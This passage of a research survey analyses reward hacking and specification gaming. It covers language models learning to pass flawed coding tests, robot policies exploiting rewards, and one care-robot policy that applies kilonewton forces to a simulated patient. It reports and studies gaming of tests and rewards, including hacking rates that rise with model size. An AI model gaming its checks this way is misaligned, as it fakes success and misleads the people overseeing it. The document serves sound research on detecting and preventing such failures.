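Beigi and colleagues also found something close to a phase transition when they trained models of different sizes on the same flawed tests with the same budget. They counted a solution as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the flawed tests but under 10% of the complete ones. The hack rate was 8% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. A trial run on the smallest model would have made the tests look fairly safe. But three rates are too few to show whether the hack rate jumps at some point between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters or climbs steadily.

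Size does not always have this effect. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, found that larger models hacked less. Even so, the best combination of model size, reward and training data still had a hacking rate of 11.9%.

There is also evidence that researchers can sometimes use small models to predict how larger ones will behave. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted the onset in a model with 4 billion. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. This makes phase transitions look more predictable, but the researchers already knew the loophole, had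 a detector for it and had sampled the larger model's behaviour before training. They were predicting when a known exploit would become common, which is easier than predicting whether a stronger learner will find a new one.

### Initial habits and task difficulty

A learner's starting behaviour matters as well as its size. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model with 1 billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the reward secretly favoured one chosen word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100.

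Training can only reinforce behaviour that turns up in a batch. With 128 stories in each batch, a word that occurs in 1.56% of stories appears in about 87% of batches, while one that occurs in 0.16% appears in fewer than one in five. Rare exploits therefore take longer to succeed for the first time. A trial run that stopped at step 40 would have caught "midnight" and probably missed "Tuesday". The starting frequencies are rough, however, because the three lowest match only one, two and three appearances in 640 stories.

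The onset depends on the training set-up as well as the starting frequency. Deng and colleagues found that sampling more answers to each problem could bring the onset forward, presumably because the model had more chances to find the exploit. Their simulator also helped them find problem orderings that delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orderings.

Harder tasks were associated with earlier or more frequent hacking in two studies, but with less hacking in a third. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), hacking began about 70 steps later on an easier set of coding problems. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text games and found that most models cheated more as the games got harder, though the models were only prompted, not trained. *Countdown-Code*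 (2026) reports lower hacking rates on a harder set of coding problems, probably because the hack itself was harder to carry out there.

Another set of Prime Intellect's runs suggests that a model learns to exploit a loophole sooner when it has little room to improve its visible reward. The model had to follow visible writing rules but was also secretly rewarded for using the word "silver". When it had to satisfy every rule to earn any visible reward, it almost never did, and "silver" reached half of the responses in 38 steps. When only the easiest rule counted, the model earned the full visible reward from the start, and "silver" took 47 steps. With seven rules and partial credit, the model could keep earning more by following the rules, and "silver" took 77 steps. The model learns by comparing responses with one another, so if they all earn the same visible reward, only the secret word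 makes some score higher than others.

How hard a task is depends on the learner, which complicates the advice to use a stronger one. A more capable model may be better at finding exploits, but it also solves more problems honestly, so it has less to gain from them. This could explain why hacking rose with size in one set of experiments and fell in another. A weak model trained on the real tasks is also a poor stand-in for a strong one. It may miss exploits that the strong model would find, or hack more because the tasks are too hard for it. If designers can't run the model they plan to use, they should at least choose trial tasks that the smaller model solves about as often as the larger one solves the real tasks.

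## Robot arms and a humanoid that earned reward for the wrong motion

Designers often reward a robot for something easier to measure than the movement they want, such as the height of one point on an object or how a video clip looks to a viewer. In two cases from 2017, a simulated arm earned the reward with the wrong movement. Neither project was designed to find loopholes.

### A brick turned upside down

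In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm had 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps, for each attempt. It learned nothing when only a finished stack earned reward, because random movements almost never produce one, so the team added smaller rewards for partial progress. In the published version, the arm can earn, per step, 0.125 for having its fingers around the brick, 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for a finished stack.

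While the team was designing these terms, the arm learned to flip the brick over, as the team's video shows. The code calculated the grasping reward from "the wrong reference point on the brick", so the arm could earn that reward without grasping the brick.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) later described the reward as the height of the brick's bottom face. A reader asked why the arm had not stacked the brick upside down on the other one, which would have raised that face even higher. One of the writers replied, in a comment on the LessWrong copy, that the reward was really a fixed bonus for getting the bottom face above 3 cm. Extra height added no reward, so flipping the brick was the easy way to get the bonus.

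If the draft used the published values, flipping earned 0.25 a step and a finished stack earned 1, so stacking still earned more. The learner settled on flipping because it was much easier to find. Here, unlike in CoastRunners, a stronger learner might have moved on to stacking.

Another failure in the same project also depended on the arm's skill. The arm held the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Suppose 100 steps remain and holding on earns 25. A stacking attempt that takes 10 steps earns 90 if it works and nothing if the arm drops the brick. Trying to stack therefore earns more reward on average only if the arm is skilled enough to succeed more than 28% of the time.

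Popov and colleagues also trained the arm to do the whole task without the intermediate rewards, using only the reward for stacking. They started each training episode partway through a successful attempt by an existing controller, so the arm was often already close to a finished stack. This method removes the reward terms in which the mistakes occurred, but it needs a person or program that can already do the task.

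### A grasp that existed only on video

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the hand-written reward with one learned from people's choices. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, called a reward model, learns to give each moment a reward that explains those choices. If $R(A)$ is the total predicted reward over clip $A$, the model assumes that

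$$P(\text{person prefers } A \text{ to } B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}.$$

For example, a lead of 2 points for clip $A$ means an 88% chance that the person picks it. The policy trains on the predicted reward while people keep comparing new clips. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a grasping task on which the method failed. The robot placed its claw between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. As Dharna and colleagues point out, the raters saw the scene from a single viewpoint. The researchers added thick white lines to help raters judge depth, which solved this particular problem.

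The reward model had learned the raters' preferences well enough, but the raters were wrong about what the claw was doing. More comparisons from the same viewpoint would probably have reinforced the trick. The designers needed different evidence, such as a second camera or the simulator's record of contact between claw and object. In another of the project's failures, the raters could see the problem, and new comparisons would have corrected the model. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, a policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

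### A vision model in place of the rater

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies with a vision model, Robometer, as the rater. Robometer uses eight frames of an attempt to estimate the probability that it succeeded. In one task, the robot had to open the middle drawer while the upper drawer was already partly open. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed and pulled the upper drawer further out.

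Over five training runs, successes rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. In control runs, which used the simulator's own record of task completion as the reward, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The pattern also appeared on a real arm, where wrong-drawer failures made up 8.3% of attempts before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

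The success rate is a poor held-out measure here, because it rises while the failure spreads. Robometer also looked accurate before training. Its AUROC, here the probability that it scores a random success above a random failure, was 0.850. That figure averages over two kinds of failure:

$$\text{AUROC}=\lambda A_{\text{wrong drawer}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. In this task $\lambda$ is about 0.17 and $A_{\text{wrong drawer}}$ is 0.539, barely better than guessing, which puts $A_{\text{other}}$ at about 0.91. Most failures were attempts in which the robot achieved very little, and Robometer scored these low. They hid its inability to tell one drawer from another.

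Luo and colleagues explain the result by saying that training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than success, as long as it scores higher than the fumbling that makes up most of the starting policy's attempts.

Designers can apply this rule before training by scoring the starting policy's attempts and comparing the average score for each outcome. Luo and colleagues did this on a task where a robot had to stack one cube and ignore a decoy. They predicted which of three layouts would lead the policy to stack the decoy more often. Training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that layout and did not raise them in the other two. This check takes much less work than a full trial run, but someone must already have thought to treat stacking the wrong object as a separate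 kind of failure.

They repaired this by rendering the frames again with every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place, so a robot that has opened the wrong drawer appears to have done nothing. After training on this version, the real arm opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts.

### A humanoid that crept forward

In each of these cases, someone who watched the robot from a good angle could see what was wrong. A humanoid walking in simulation is harder to judge by eye, so its designers rely more on logged numbers and automatic tests. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes how several of those numbers were misleading about one simulated 1.91 m humanoid during four stages of training with PPO. The results come from one author's single line of training, with one seed and no physical robot, so they can't show how common these failures are. But several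 of the explanations are simple arithmetic that also applies to other robots.

The first problem was drift. A walking robot usually earns reward for matching a commanded velocity. When the command is to stand still and the robot moves at speed $v$, a common formula for this reward is $e^{-v^2/\sigma^2}$, known as a Gaussian kernel. It gives 1 for perfect stillness, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward falls as speed increases. Bora used $\sigma=0.5$ metres per second. At a speed of 0.2 the reward is

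$$e^{-0.2^2/0.5^2}=e^{-0.16}\approx 0.85,$$

so a robot that should be standing still can travel 12 metres in a minute and keep 85% of the tracking reward.

The reward curve is flat at the top, so near zero speed the robot loses only about $v^2/\sigma^2$, which shrinks much faster than the speed itself. Any benefit proportional to speed will therefore outweigh the loss when the speed is low enough. If stepping forward makes balancing easier, and this is worth 1 point of reward for each metre per second, then among speeds below 1 metre per second the total, $e^{-4v^2}+v$, is highest at about 0.13 metres per second, not at zero. A smaller benefit makes the drift slower but doesn't eliminate it. Bora's policy crept forward every time it was commanded to stand still.

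The fix was a penalty of $1.5\,|v|$ that applies only when the command is zero. This penalty also grows in proportion to speed, and in the example it exceeds the balancing benefit at every speed, so standing still scores best. After the change, Bora measured a drift of 0.01 to 0.04 metres per second.

Other projects use the same kernel. *LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) used it with the same $\sigma$ for a four-legged robot, but also penalised mechanical power, which probably discourages needless movement. Designers can check for the problem on paper by calculating the formula's value at the smallest drift they would object to.

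### A waist held at its limit

For training on rough terrain, Bora removed the penalty on turning the waist. The settings came from another robot, which turns with its hips and doesn't need one. The humanoid then walked with its waist twisted to its 45° limit on every step.

The reward no longer had a term for the waist, but the waist angle still had small effects on other things, such as balance. If twisting further in one direction always helps a little, the best angle is as far as the joint will go. A penalty that grows with the square of the angle can prevent this, because it eventually outweighs the benefit.

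The twisted policy looked better in the logged results. It earned a reward of 27.4, against 25.7 for the corrected policy, and fell in 2.8% of episodes, against 5.3%. The two policies trained on different rewards, so their totals aren't strictly comparable. But falls are a physical outcome that a designer might well choose as a held-out measure, and the twisted policy also did better on that. The problem was obvious in the record of the waist joint, whose angle never changed. A routine check of how often each joint sits at its limit would catch this kind of failure even if nobody suspected the waist.

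In the final version, the robot receives a target angle for its waist and earns reward for matching it. The target is zero half the time, so the robot still learns to walk facing forward.

### A test of leg lifting that the robot could not fail

Bora trained the humanoid to lift one leg by having it copy a reference motion, a sequence of joint angles written in advance. The curriculum started with a small lift and moved to larger ones in steps. An automatic gate let the robot advance to the next step if its tracking error, averaged over ten joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians (about 14°).

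The robot kept both feet on the ground. Its hip missed the target by 59°, or 1.03 radians, yet the logged average error was only 0.06 to 0.07. If one joint out of ten misses by 1.03 radians for 30% of the motion, it adds only

$$\frac{0.3\times 1.03}{10}\approx 0.03$$

radians to the average. Even if every other joint were perfect, the hip would have to miss by more than 8 radians, over a full turn, to fail the check. Adding a rule against falling did not help, because a robot with both feet on the ground doesn't fall.

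The gate raised the difficulty seven times, about as fast as its settings allowed, and never blocked an increase. Bora argues that a gate that always opens gives no information about skill. A robot that was ready every time would produce the same record, so this record doesn't prove that the gate is broken, but it is a good reason to watch the robot.

The replacement uses the largest error among the joints that are supposed to move. It also requires the lifted foot to carry less than 1 newton of force for part of the motion and to reach a minimum height. These limits can also be too strict. One version required the foot to be off the ground for 50% of the swing, but in the reference motion at half size it was off the ground for only about 30%. Bora recommends playing the reference motion on the robot first to see what score is possible.

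Random exploration produced another false reading. PPO adds noise to the robot's actions during training to find better ones. In the training logs, the foot reached 61 to 69% of its target height, but without the noise it did not lift at all. The noise had been tipping the foot onto its toe while it still carried weight. Anyone inspecting a trial run should therefore replay the policy without exploration noise, unless the policy will also act randomly in use.

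### When the reference motion is impossible

The robot also failed to lift its leg because the reference pose was unbalanced, which no change of reward could fix. The pose put the robot's centre of mass 21 cm to the side of its supporting foot, so a robot that copied it exactly would have fallen over. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration, but none made the robot stand on one leg.

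Leaning the supporting leg by 20° brought the centre of mass to within 2 cm of the supporting foot. The next change fed the reference motion directly to the joints and let the policy learn only corrections to it. Even with no corrections from the policy, the adjusted reference kept the lifted foot off the ground throughout the lift.

The robot stayed on both feet because the task as written was impossible, and changing the reward only changed which possible motion it learned. A designer who treats every bad rollout as a loophole could waste a lot of time revising the reward in a case like this.

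But for some skills, a reference motion does not need this much checking. *MimicAgent* (Nayak, Parameswaran and colleagues, 2026) generated motions for four-legged robots without simulating the forces involved. It checked basics such as joint limits and feet sinking into the floor, and left reinforcement learning to find a physically possible motion. Some of the resulting policies worked on real robots. Standing on one leg, however, leaves little room for error.

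### A push test that ranked the pushes wrongly

To test the humanoid's balance, Bora reset many simulated copies together, waited a fixed time and pushed them all at once. A push of 0.5 metres per second from one side knocked over 88% of them, but a push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side knocked over only 50%.

A walking robot is easier to topple at some points in its stride than at others. All the copies had started together, so each push hit them at nearly the same point in their stride. The test therefore measured the chance of falling at that point rather than the average over a whole stride. Adding more copies would have made the measurement more precise without correcting this error.

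Bora then pushed each copy at a random time within a one-second window, longer than a full stride. The results now made sense:

| Strength of push (metres per second) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that fell while walking | 3% | 27% | 35% | 47% |
| Share that fell while standing | 10% | 38% | 44% | 62% |

A large difference between pushes from the left and pushes from the right also disappeared. A designer who trusted the first test might have changed the reward to fix a one-sided weakness that the robot did not have.

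The test summary was also misleading. It reported the largest push that the robot survived in at least one direction, although the claim was that the robot could survive that push from every direction. One clean result was enough for the summary to count a push as survived, even though 38% of the copies fell in another direction.

### Exploits caught in simulation

Kordos and colleagues caught a loophole before using a physical robot. They trained versions of a policy for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, to cross rough ground in simulation. One version, trained without limits on forces, joint speeds or body tilt, learned to cross fairly difficult terrain by exploiting inaccuracies in the simulator. It exceeded the limit it broke most often in 53.4% of control steps, compared with 0.5% for the full method. The team classed this version as unfit for deployment and tested two others on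 the real robot.

The terrain score alone would not have ruled it out so clearly, since its level of 2.5 was not far below the full method's 3.1. The limits describe what the hardware can withstand, so they provided a separate check on whether the movement made sense outside the simulator.

The full method enforces those limits during training by treating a violation as a chance that the episode ends, which lowers the robot's expected future reward. A version that instead subtracted points for each violation broke the joint force limit about 15 times as often.

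A trial run that ends episodes early can also miss exploits that would appear if the episodes continued. Simulated walkers usually restart when their torso drops below a set height, which saves time on robots that have already fallen. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Batra and colleagues removed this rule from a humanoid task and searched for as many different gaits as possible. The robot fell over at once and learned to slide forward on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground.

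A policy that rarely breaks limits in simulation can still fail on hardware. Kordos and colleagues tested two versions on the real robot, one of which had no penalty on energy use. That version rarely broke a limit in simulation and had the best terrain score there, 3.7. On the hardest real course, which had two platforms and a downward ramp, it failed all five attempts, while the full method succeeded in four out of five.

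The version without the energy penalty had learned a bounding gait that left all four feet off the ground about a quarter of the time, which probably made it sensitive to small timing errors. When the team added a 20-millisecond control delay to the simulation, this version's velocity error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 metres per second, while the full method's rose only from 0.19 to 0.26. The team ran this test to explain the failures on the real robot, but other designers could run it before they try their controller on a real robot.

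## Robot rewards written by language models and judged by people

Bora fixed the humanoid's faults by hand, editing the reward and retraining after each one. Iterative reward design automates most of this work with a language model. The model writes several reward functions as code, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy on each, a score ranks the policies, and the model revises the reward that produced the best one. Each candidate is a draft reward, but the loop searches for a high score, so a loophole may go unnoticed unless someone also watches the robots.

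### Eureka's loop

Most later systems build on *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which gave GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code, but no existing reward, and asked it to write a reward function in Python. Each search ran for five rounds, with 16 candidate functions per round. Ma and colleagues used PPO to train a policy on each candidate, then selected the candidate whose policy did best on a separate task score, such as the success rate. They gave GPT-4 the winning code and a summary of how the value of each reward term had changed during training, which they call reward reflection, and GPT-4 wrote the next 16 candidates.

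This puts one optimisation inside another. If $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the policy that comes from training on reward $R$, and $F$ is the task score, the search looks for

$$R^*\in\arg\max_R F(\mathcal{A}(R)).$$

Training raises $R$, and selection keeps whichever reward leads to a high $F$. The search can therefore exploit a flaw in $F$ even if the language model doesn't know how $F$ works.

Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. A few of the successful rewards correlated negatively with the expert's, so a designer can't judge a candidate reward by how closely it resembles a human design.

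*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one real round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm must press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, and all eight passed an automatic check that the code ran. PPO trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in 0%. Eureka kept the best reward and showed the language model how that reward's terms for reaching, pressing and centring had changed. The model then revised the code.

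The 0% result alone doesn't reveal a loophole, since that policy may have scored badly on its own reward too.

### Six methods and 30 design choices

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, introduces BIRD, a program that runs 14 such methods on shared code. The BIRD team compared six of them on 21 simulated tasks:

- ten tabletop tasks for a robot arm in Meta-World
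- five movement and control tasks in MuJoCo
- four care tasks in Assistax, such as feeding a patient
- walking and crawling in HumanoidBench

Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward without access to the reference reward, the human-written reward that comes with each environment. Four of the six methods, including Eureka, still used the reference reward to rank candidates, except in Meta-World, where they used the success rate. A fifth, CARD, wrote one candidate at a time and did no ranking. The sixth, RDA, ranks candidates by a vision model's ratings of video frames (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*).

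REvolve, which evolves several groups of rewards in parallel instead of keeping only the best reward, did best on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. No other method was consistently better than the rest.

The team then tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied. They used nine Meta-World and MuJoCo tasks, with five seeds each. Four choices clearly raised the benchmark score:

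- judging a candidate by the saved policy that earned the most of the candidate's own reward, instead of the last one saved
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking candidates by task success
- keeping four turns of history in the prompt

With 30 choices and 95% confidence intervals, about one would look clearly helpful by chance even if none worked. Four is more than that, but any one of them could still be a fluke.

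The BIRD team found no clear benefit from some choices, including feedback on the separate terms of the reward, which is the idea behind Eureka's reward reflection. Ma and colleagues had found that removing reward reflection lowered the average score on nine tasks by 28.6%. The reason for the difference is unclear because the two results come from different tasks and language models, and the BIRD team did not vary the model.

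The team also measured how far the generated rewards were from the human-designed reference reward. On their scale, 0 means that two rewards have the same optimal policies, and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. The search improved the policies, but over five rounds on Meta-World the average distance rose slightly for every method they measured. Being closer to the reference reward also didn't predict a better benchmark score.

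Finally, the team added five simple design choices to RDA to produce two new methods, which ranked first and second across the 21 tasks. All these comparisons use benchmark scores, so a design choice that helps the search exploit a flawed score would also count as an improvement. To address this, the team asked people to judge the robots.

### Two raters and 257 clips

Two of the paper's authors rated 257 clips of learned policies on two five-point scales. The completion scale measured whether the robot had done the task, and the naturalness scale measured whether it had done it in the way the rater expected. The raters did not know which method had produced each clip. The table shows the benchmark scores and completion ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. A rank correlation of 1 means the scores and ratings put the clips in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

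| Suite | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean completion rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

The two low correlations have different causes. On Assistax, the raters judged the robot more favorably than the benchmark did. They could see the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but often couldn't tell from that distance whether the tool was touching the target. Giving them better evidence would help. On HumanoidBench, the benchmark gave high scores to upright forward movement that the raters did not regard as walking or crawling. Fixing that requires a better reward.

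Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. But the raters gave the lowest possible naturalness score in 70 of 73 ratings on that suite, so these nine were not unusually strange. A high reference reward did not indicate a natural gait, though this doesn't show that higher reward made the movement worse.

The two raters helped write the paper, so their ratings are weak evidence of what people in general would think. They also agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54 on the 17 clips both rated) than about completion (0.83 on 24 clips), though both samples are small. Most of their uncertainty was about the robot arms. They were highly confident in 47% of their naturalness ratings on Assistax and 60% on Meta-World, but in all of them on HumanoidBench.

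An earlier study with outside raters suggests that people do agree about badly unnatural humanoid movement. In *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024), 46 students compared pairs of clips from two methods, only the first of which had learned from recordings of human motion. The methods earned similar rewards on most tasks. No responses rated the second method's movement as more natural, and only 4% rated the two as equal. On one task, the second method earned more reward by rolling up stairs.

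### Three kilonewtons on a patient's arm

One of the Assistax tasks is to scratch a patient's arm. The target is a contact force of 3 newtons and a speed of 0.1 metres per second. Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025), in *Assistax*, give a reward for scratching near the right spot that depends on the speed $v$ and force $f$:

$$r=4\times\frac{v}{0.1}\,e^{-v/0.1}\times\frac{f}{3}\,e^{-f/3}.$$

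At the target speed and force, this is worth $4e^{-2}\approx 0.54$ points a step. At 3,000 newtons it is nearly zero, but it never goes negative. The robot also earns up to 1 point a step for keeping the tool near the target, however hard it presses. Ten violent steps in an episode of 1,000 would therefore lower the robot's total by about 5 points out of roughly 1,500 possible.

One policy in the BIRD team's study scored well on this reward but at one point applied over 3 kilonewtons to the patient's arm, about a thousand times the target and enough to cause severe pain. The force figure may be unreliable, because Assistax uses rigid shapes to run faster, and collisions between them can produce brief spikes that soft tissue would absorb. But the reward would score a real blow the same way.

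Force is hard to see on video, so a human rater could miss it as well. The policy scored badly on Assistax's separate reward for human preferences, which by default favours forces between 1.5 and 3.5 newtons. But the force term in that reward also never falls below zero, so a single blow in an otherwise gentle episode would barely change the total. Recording the largest force in each episode would be a more reliable check.

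### Scripted policies that hop and rock

The learning algorithm was another possible cause of the strange movements in the HumanoidBench policies. The BIRD team had trained them with a fast algorithm called FastTD3. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) found in *FastTD3* that the same reward gave a humanoid a natural walk under PPO but abrupt arm movements under FastTD3. Stronger penalties smoothed the FastTD3 gait, but with those penalties PPO produced a robot that walked too slowly.

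To test whether the reward or the learning algorithm, FastTD3, was at fault, the BIRD team wrote two policies by hand. One hops while facing backwards and the other rocks in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the high-scoring learned policies. Since neither was trained, their scores could not come from an oddity of FastTD3, so the fault was in the reward.

The walking reward in *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) multiplies scores for posture, effort and speed. The effort score never falls below 0.8, so flailing reduces the reward by at most 20%. No term measures how the legs move. If the code measures speed along a fixed direction in the room, as the main text describes, the way the robot faces doesn't affect the reward either.

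The crawling reward adds its terms together. Inside the tunnel, each step earns

$$0.1\,e+0.25\,h+0.25\,o+0.4\,s,$$

where $e$ is the score for low effort, $h$ for height, $o$ for body orientation and $s$ for forward speed, each at most 1. A robot that holds the crawling pose without going anywhere can earn up to 0.6 a step, or 600 points in a full episode. The benchmark counts 700 as success.

The robot can make up the difference by rocking back and forth, because the speed score rises when the robot moves forward but can't go below zero when it moves back. If the robot could keep its pose while moving forward at 1 metre per second for half the steps and returning during the other half, it would earn another 0.2 a step. That makes 800 points with no progress through the tunnel.

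For its main comparison of methods, the BIRD team instead scored crawling by average forward speed, which would give rocking in place a score near zero. The team used the same kind of measure for walking, but there it would not detect a robot that hops backwards at the right speed. Rocking in place fails the crawling task under any interpretation, but whether the hop fails the walking task depends on the intended objective. HumanoidBench's written goal for walking is to move forward at about 1 metre per second without falling, and the hop arguably achieves that.

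The scripts prove that the loopholes exist, but not that a learner would find those particular movements. When a reward ignores how the legs move, the gait depends on the learning algorithm. PPO might have produced a natural walk from the same reward formula, and no one would have noticed the loophole.

### When a flawed score chooses the reward

HumanoidBench also has a package-delivery task. Lee and colleagues instructed the robot to stand behind the package, keep contact with it and push it to the target. When they ran Eureka, which selected rewards by success rate, the robot threw or kicked the package to the target instead. Throwing counts as success, so selecting by success rate gave no grounds to reject a reward that encouraged it.

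Searching over many candidate rewards makes it more likely that one will lead to an exploit of the task score, just as running more seeds does. If 5% of candidates led to an exploit, a search over 40 independent candidates would find one about 87% of the time. The search would then select the exploit if it outscored every policy that did the task as intended. Real candidates are not independent, because each round revises the reward that won the previous round. Once an exploit wins, the next candidates are therefore revisions of the reward that produced it.

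No policy trains directly on the task score, so it is a held-out measure for each policy. But the search uses it to decide which rewards to keep, so checking the final policy against the same score can't reveal a flaw in the score. The designers need another measure that plays no part in the selection.

RDA replaces the task score with a vision model that watches the rollouts. On the package task, one of its early policies delivered the package every time but scored only 0.30 out of 1 for following the instructions, because the robot leaned on the box with its torso. The vision model identified this, the language model rewrote the reward to require contact with both hands, and the score rose to 0.68 by the last round, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. Across four HumanoidBench tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 for following instructions and Eureka 0.47, although RDA succeeded slightly less often. The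 instruction-following scores came from GPT-4.1, though, so they show that one AI model gave higher ratings to what another had selected.

BIRD compared a language model judge, Claude Opus 5, with human raters. On high-scoring policies, the judge's completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, while the human ratings differed by about 0.23. Some of the judge's disagreement could be justified where the benchmark is wrong, but the gap suggests the judge has trouble telling good policies from very good ones. The judge also rated clips in which the camera angle hid the task's outcome. People noticed the problem, and the team rendered the clips again.

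Ma and colleagues taught a humanoid to run by replacing Eureka's automatic summary with a person's written comments on the humanoid's behaviour. They then showed videos of this runner and one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward to 20 people who were new to the project. The runner trained with human comments was slightly slower, so a search that ranked rewards by speed would have rejected it, but a large majority of the viewers preferred it.

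## Objectives written in temporal logic and other formal languages

Designers can write an objective as a formula in temporal logic instead of a sum of rewards. Each rollout either satisfies the formula or violates it, and the learner tries to maximize the probability of satisfying it.

A formula has an exact meaning, but that meaning can differ from what the designers wanted. They also have to translate the formula into a reward before a learner can train on it, and the translation can introduce errors.

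### Always, eventually and until

Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is at the charger". It joins them with "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "not" ($\neg$) and "if" ($\rightarrow$), and adds operators for time:

- $\mathsf{G}\,a$ ("always") means that $a$ is true at every step from now on.
- $\mathsf{F}\,a$ ("eventually") means that $a$ is true at some step, now or later.
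- $a\,\mathsf{U}\,b$ ("until") means that $b$ becomes true at some step and $a$ is true at every step before it.

A robot that must reach the charger and never enter the stairwell has the objective $\mathsf{F}\,\text{charger}\wedge\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{stairwell}$. The operators also nest, so $\mathsf{FG}\,a$ means that $a$ eventually becomes true and stays true forever, and $\mathsf{GF}\,a$ means that $a$ recurs forever.

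*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a goal that reward points express badly. A robot must reach a goal without ever touching a bad state. The first route passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. The second route avoids bad states and reaches the goal, except that with probability $p$ the robot slips into a bad state and stays there forever. The second route is better for any $p$ below 1, because the first always breaks the rule.

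Suppose the goal earns 1 point, each step in a bad state costs $r$ points, and the discount is 0.8. The risky route then scores higher only if

$$r(1-5p)>0.8\,p.$$

With $p=0.1$, any penalty above 0.16 works. With $p=0.3$, the left side is negative, so no penalty works. A larger penalty makes the problem worse because a robot that slips incurs it at every step. The formula $\neg\text{bad}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{goal}$ ranks the routes correctly for any $p$.

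### Turning a formula into a reward

One method measures how comfortably a rollout satisfies the formula. Signal temporal logic (STL) uses numerical conditions such as "distance below 10 metres" and attaches time limits to its operators. It gives each rollout a robustness score $\rho$, which is positive if the rollout satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For a condition $f(s)<c$, the score at step $t$ is the margin $c-f(s_t)$. The operators combine these margins:

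$$\rho(\mathsf{G}\,a)=\min_t \rho_t(a),\qquad \rho(\mathsf{F}\,a)=\max_t \rho_t(a),\qquad \rho(a\wedge b)=\min\{\rho(a),\rho(b)\}.$$

"Always" takes the minimum of the margins at each step because one bad step breaks it, and "eventually" takes the maximum because one good step is enough. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) gives the example of a value that must eventually lie between 5 and 10. If the value is 11, then 6, then 7, the margins are −1, 1 and 2, so the rollout scores 2. If the formula required "always" instead, the same rollout would score −1.

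Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, used robustness directly as the reward, with a variant of the logic that does not require time limits. In one task, a simulated arm with three joints had to come within 0.2 of a goal and stay there, while keeping its distance from two obstacles:

$$\mathsf{FG}(d_{\text{goal}}<0.2)\;\wedge\;\mathsf{G}(d_1>r_1\wedge d_2>r_2).$$

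The arm learned faster than with hand-written rewards and ended with higher robustness. That comparison favours the new method, though, because robustness was also its training objective.

Robustness ranks failures as well as successes, sometimes oddly. If the arm stops 0.3 from the goal and touches nothing, it scores −0.1. If it reaches the goal but cuts 0.05 into an obstacle on the way, it scores −0.05. Until the arm learns to reach the goal without hitting the obstacle, it will get more reward for colliding than for stopping short.

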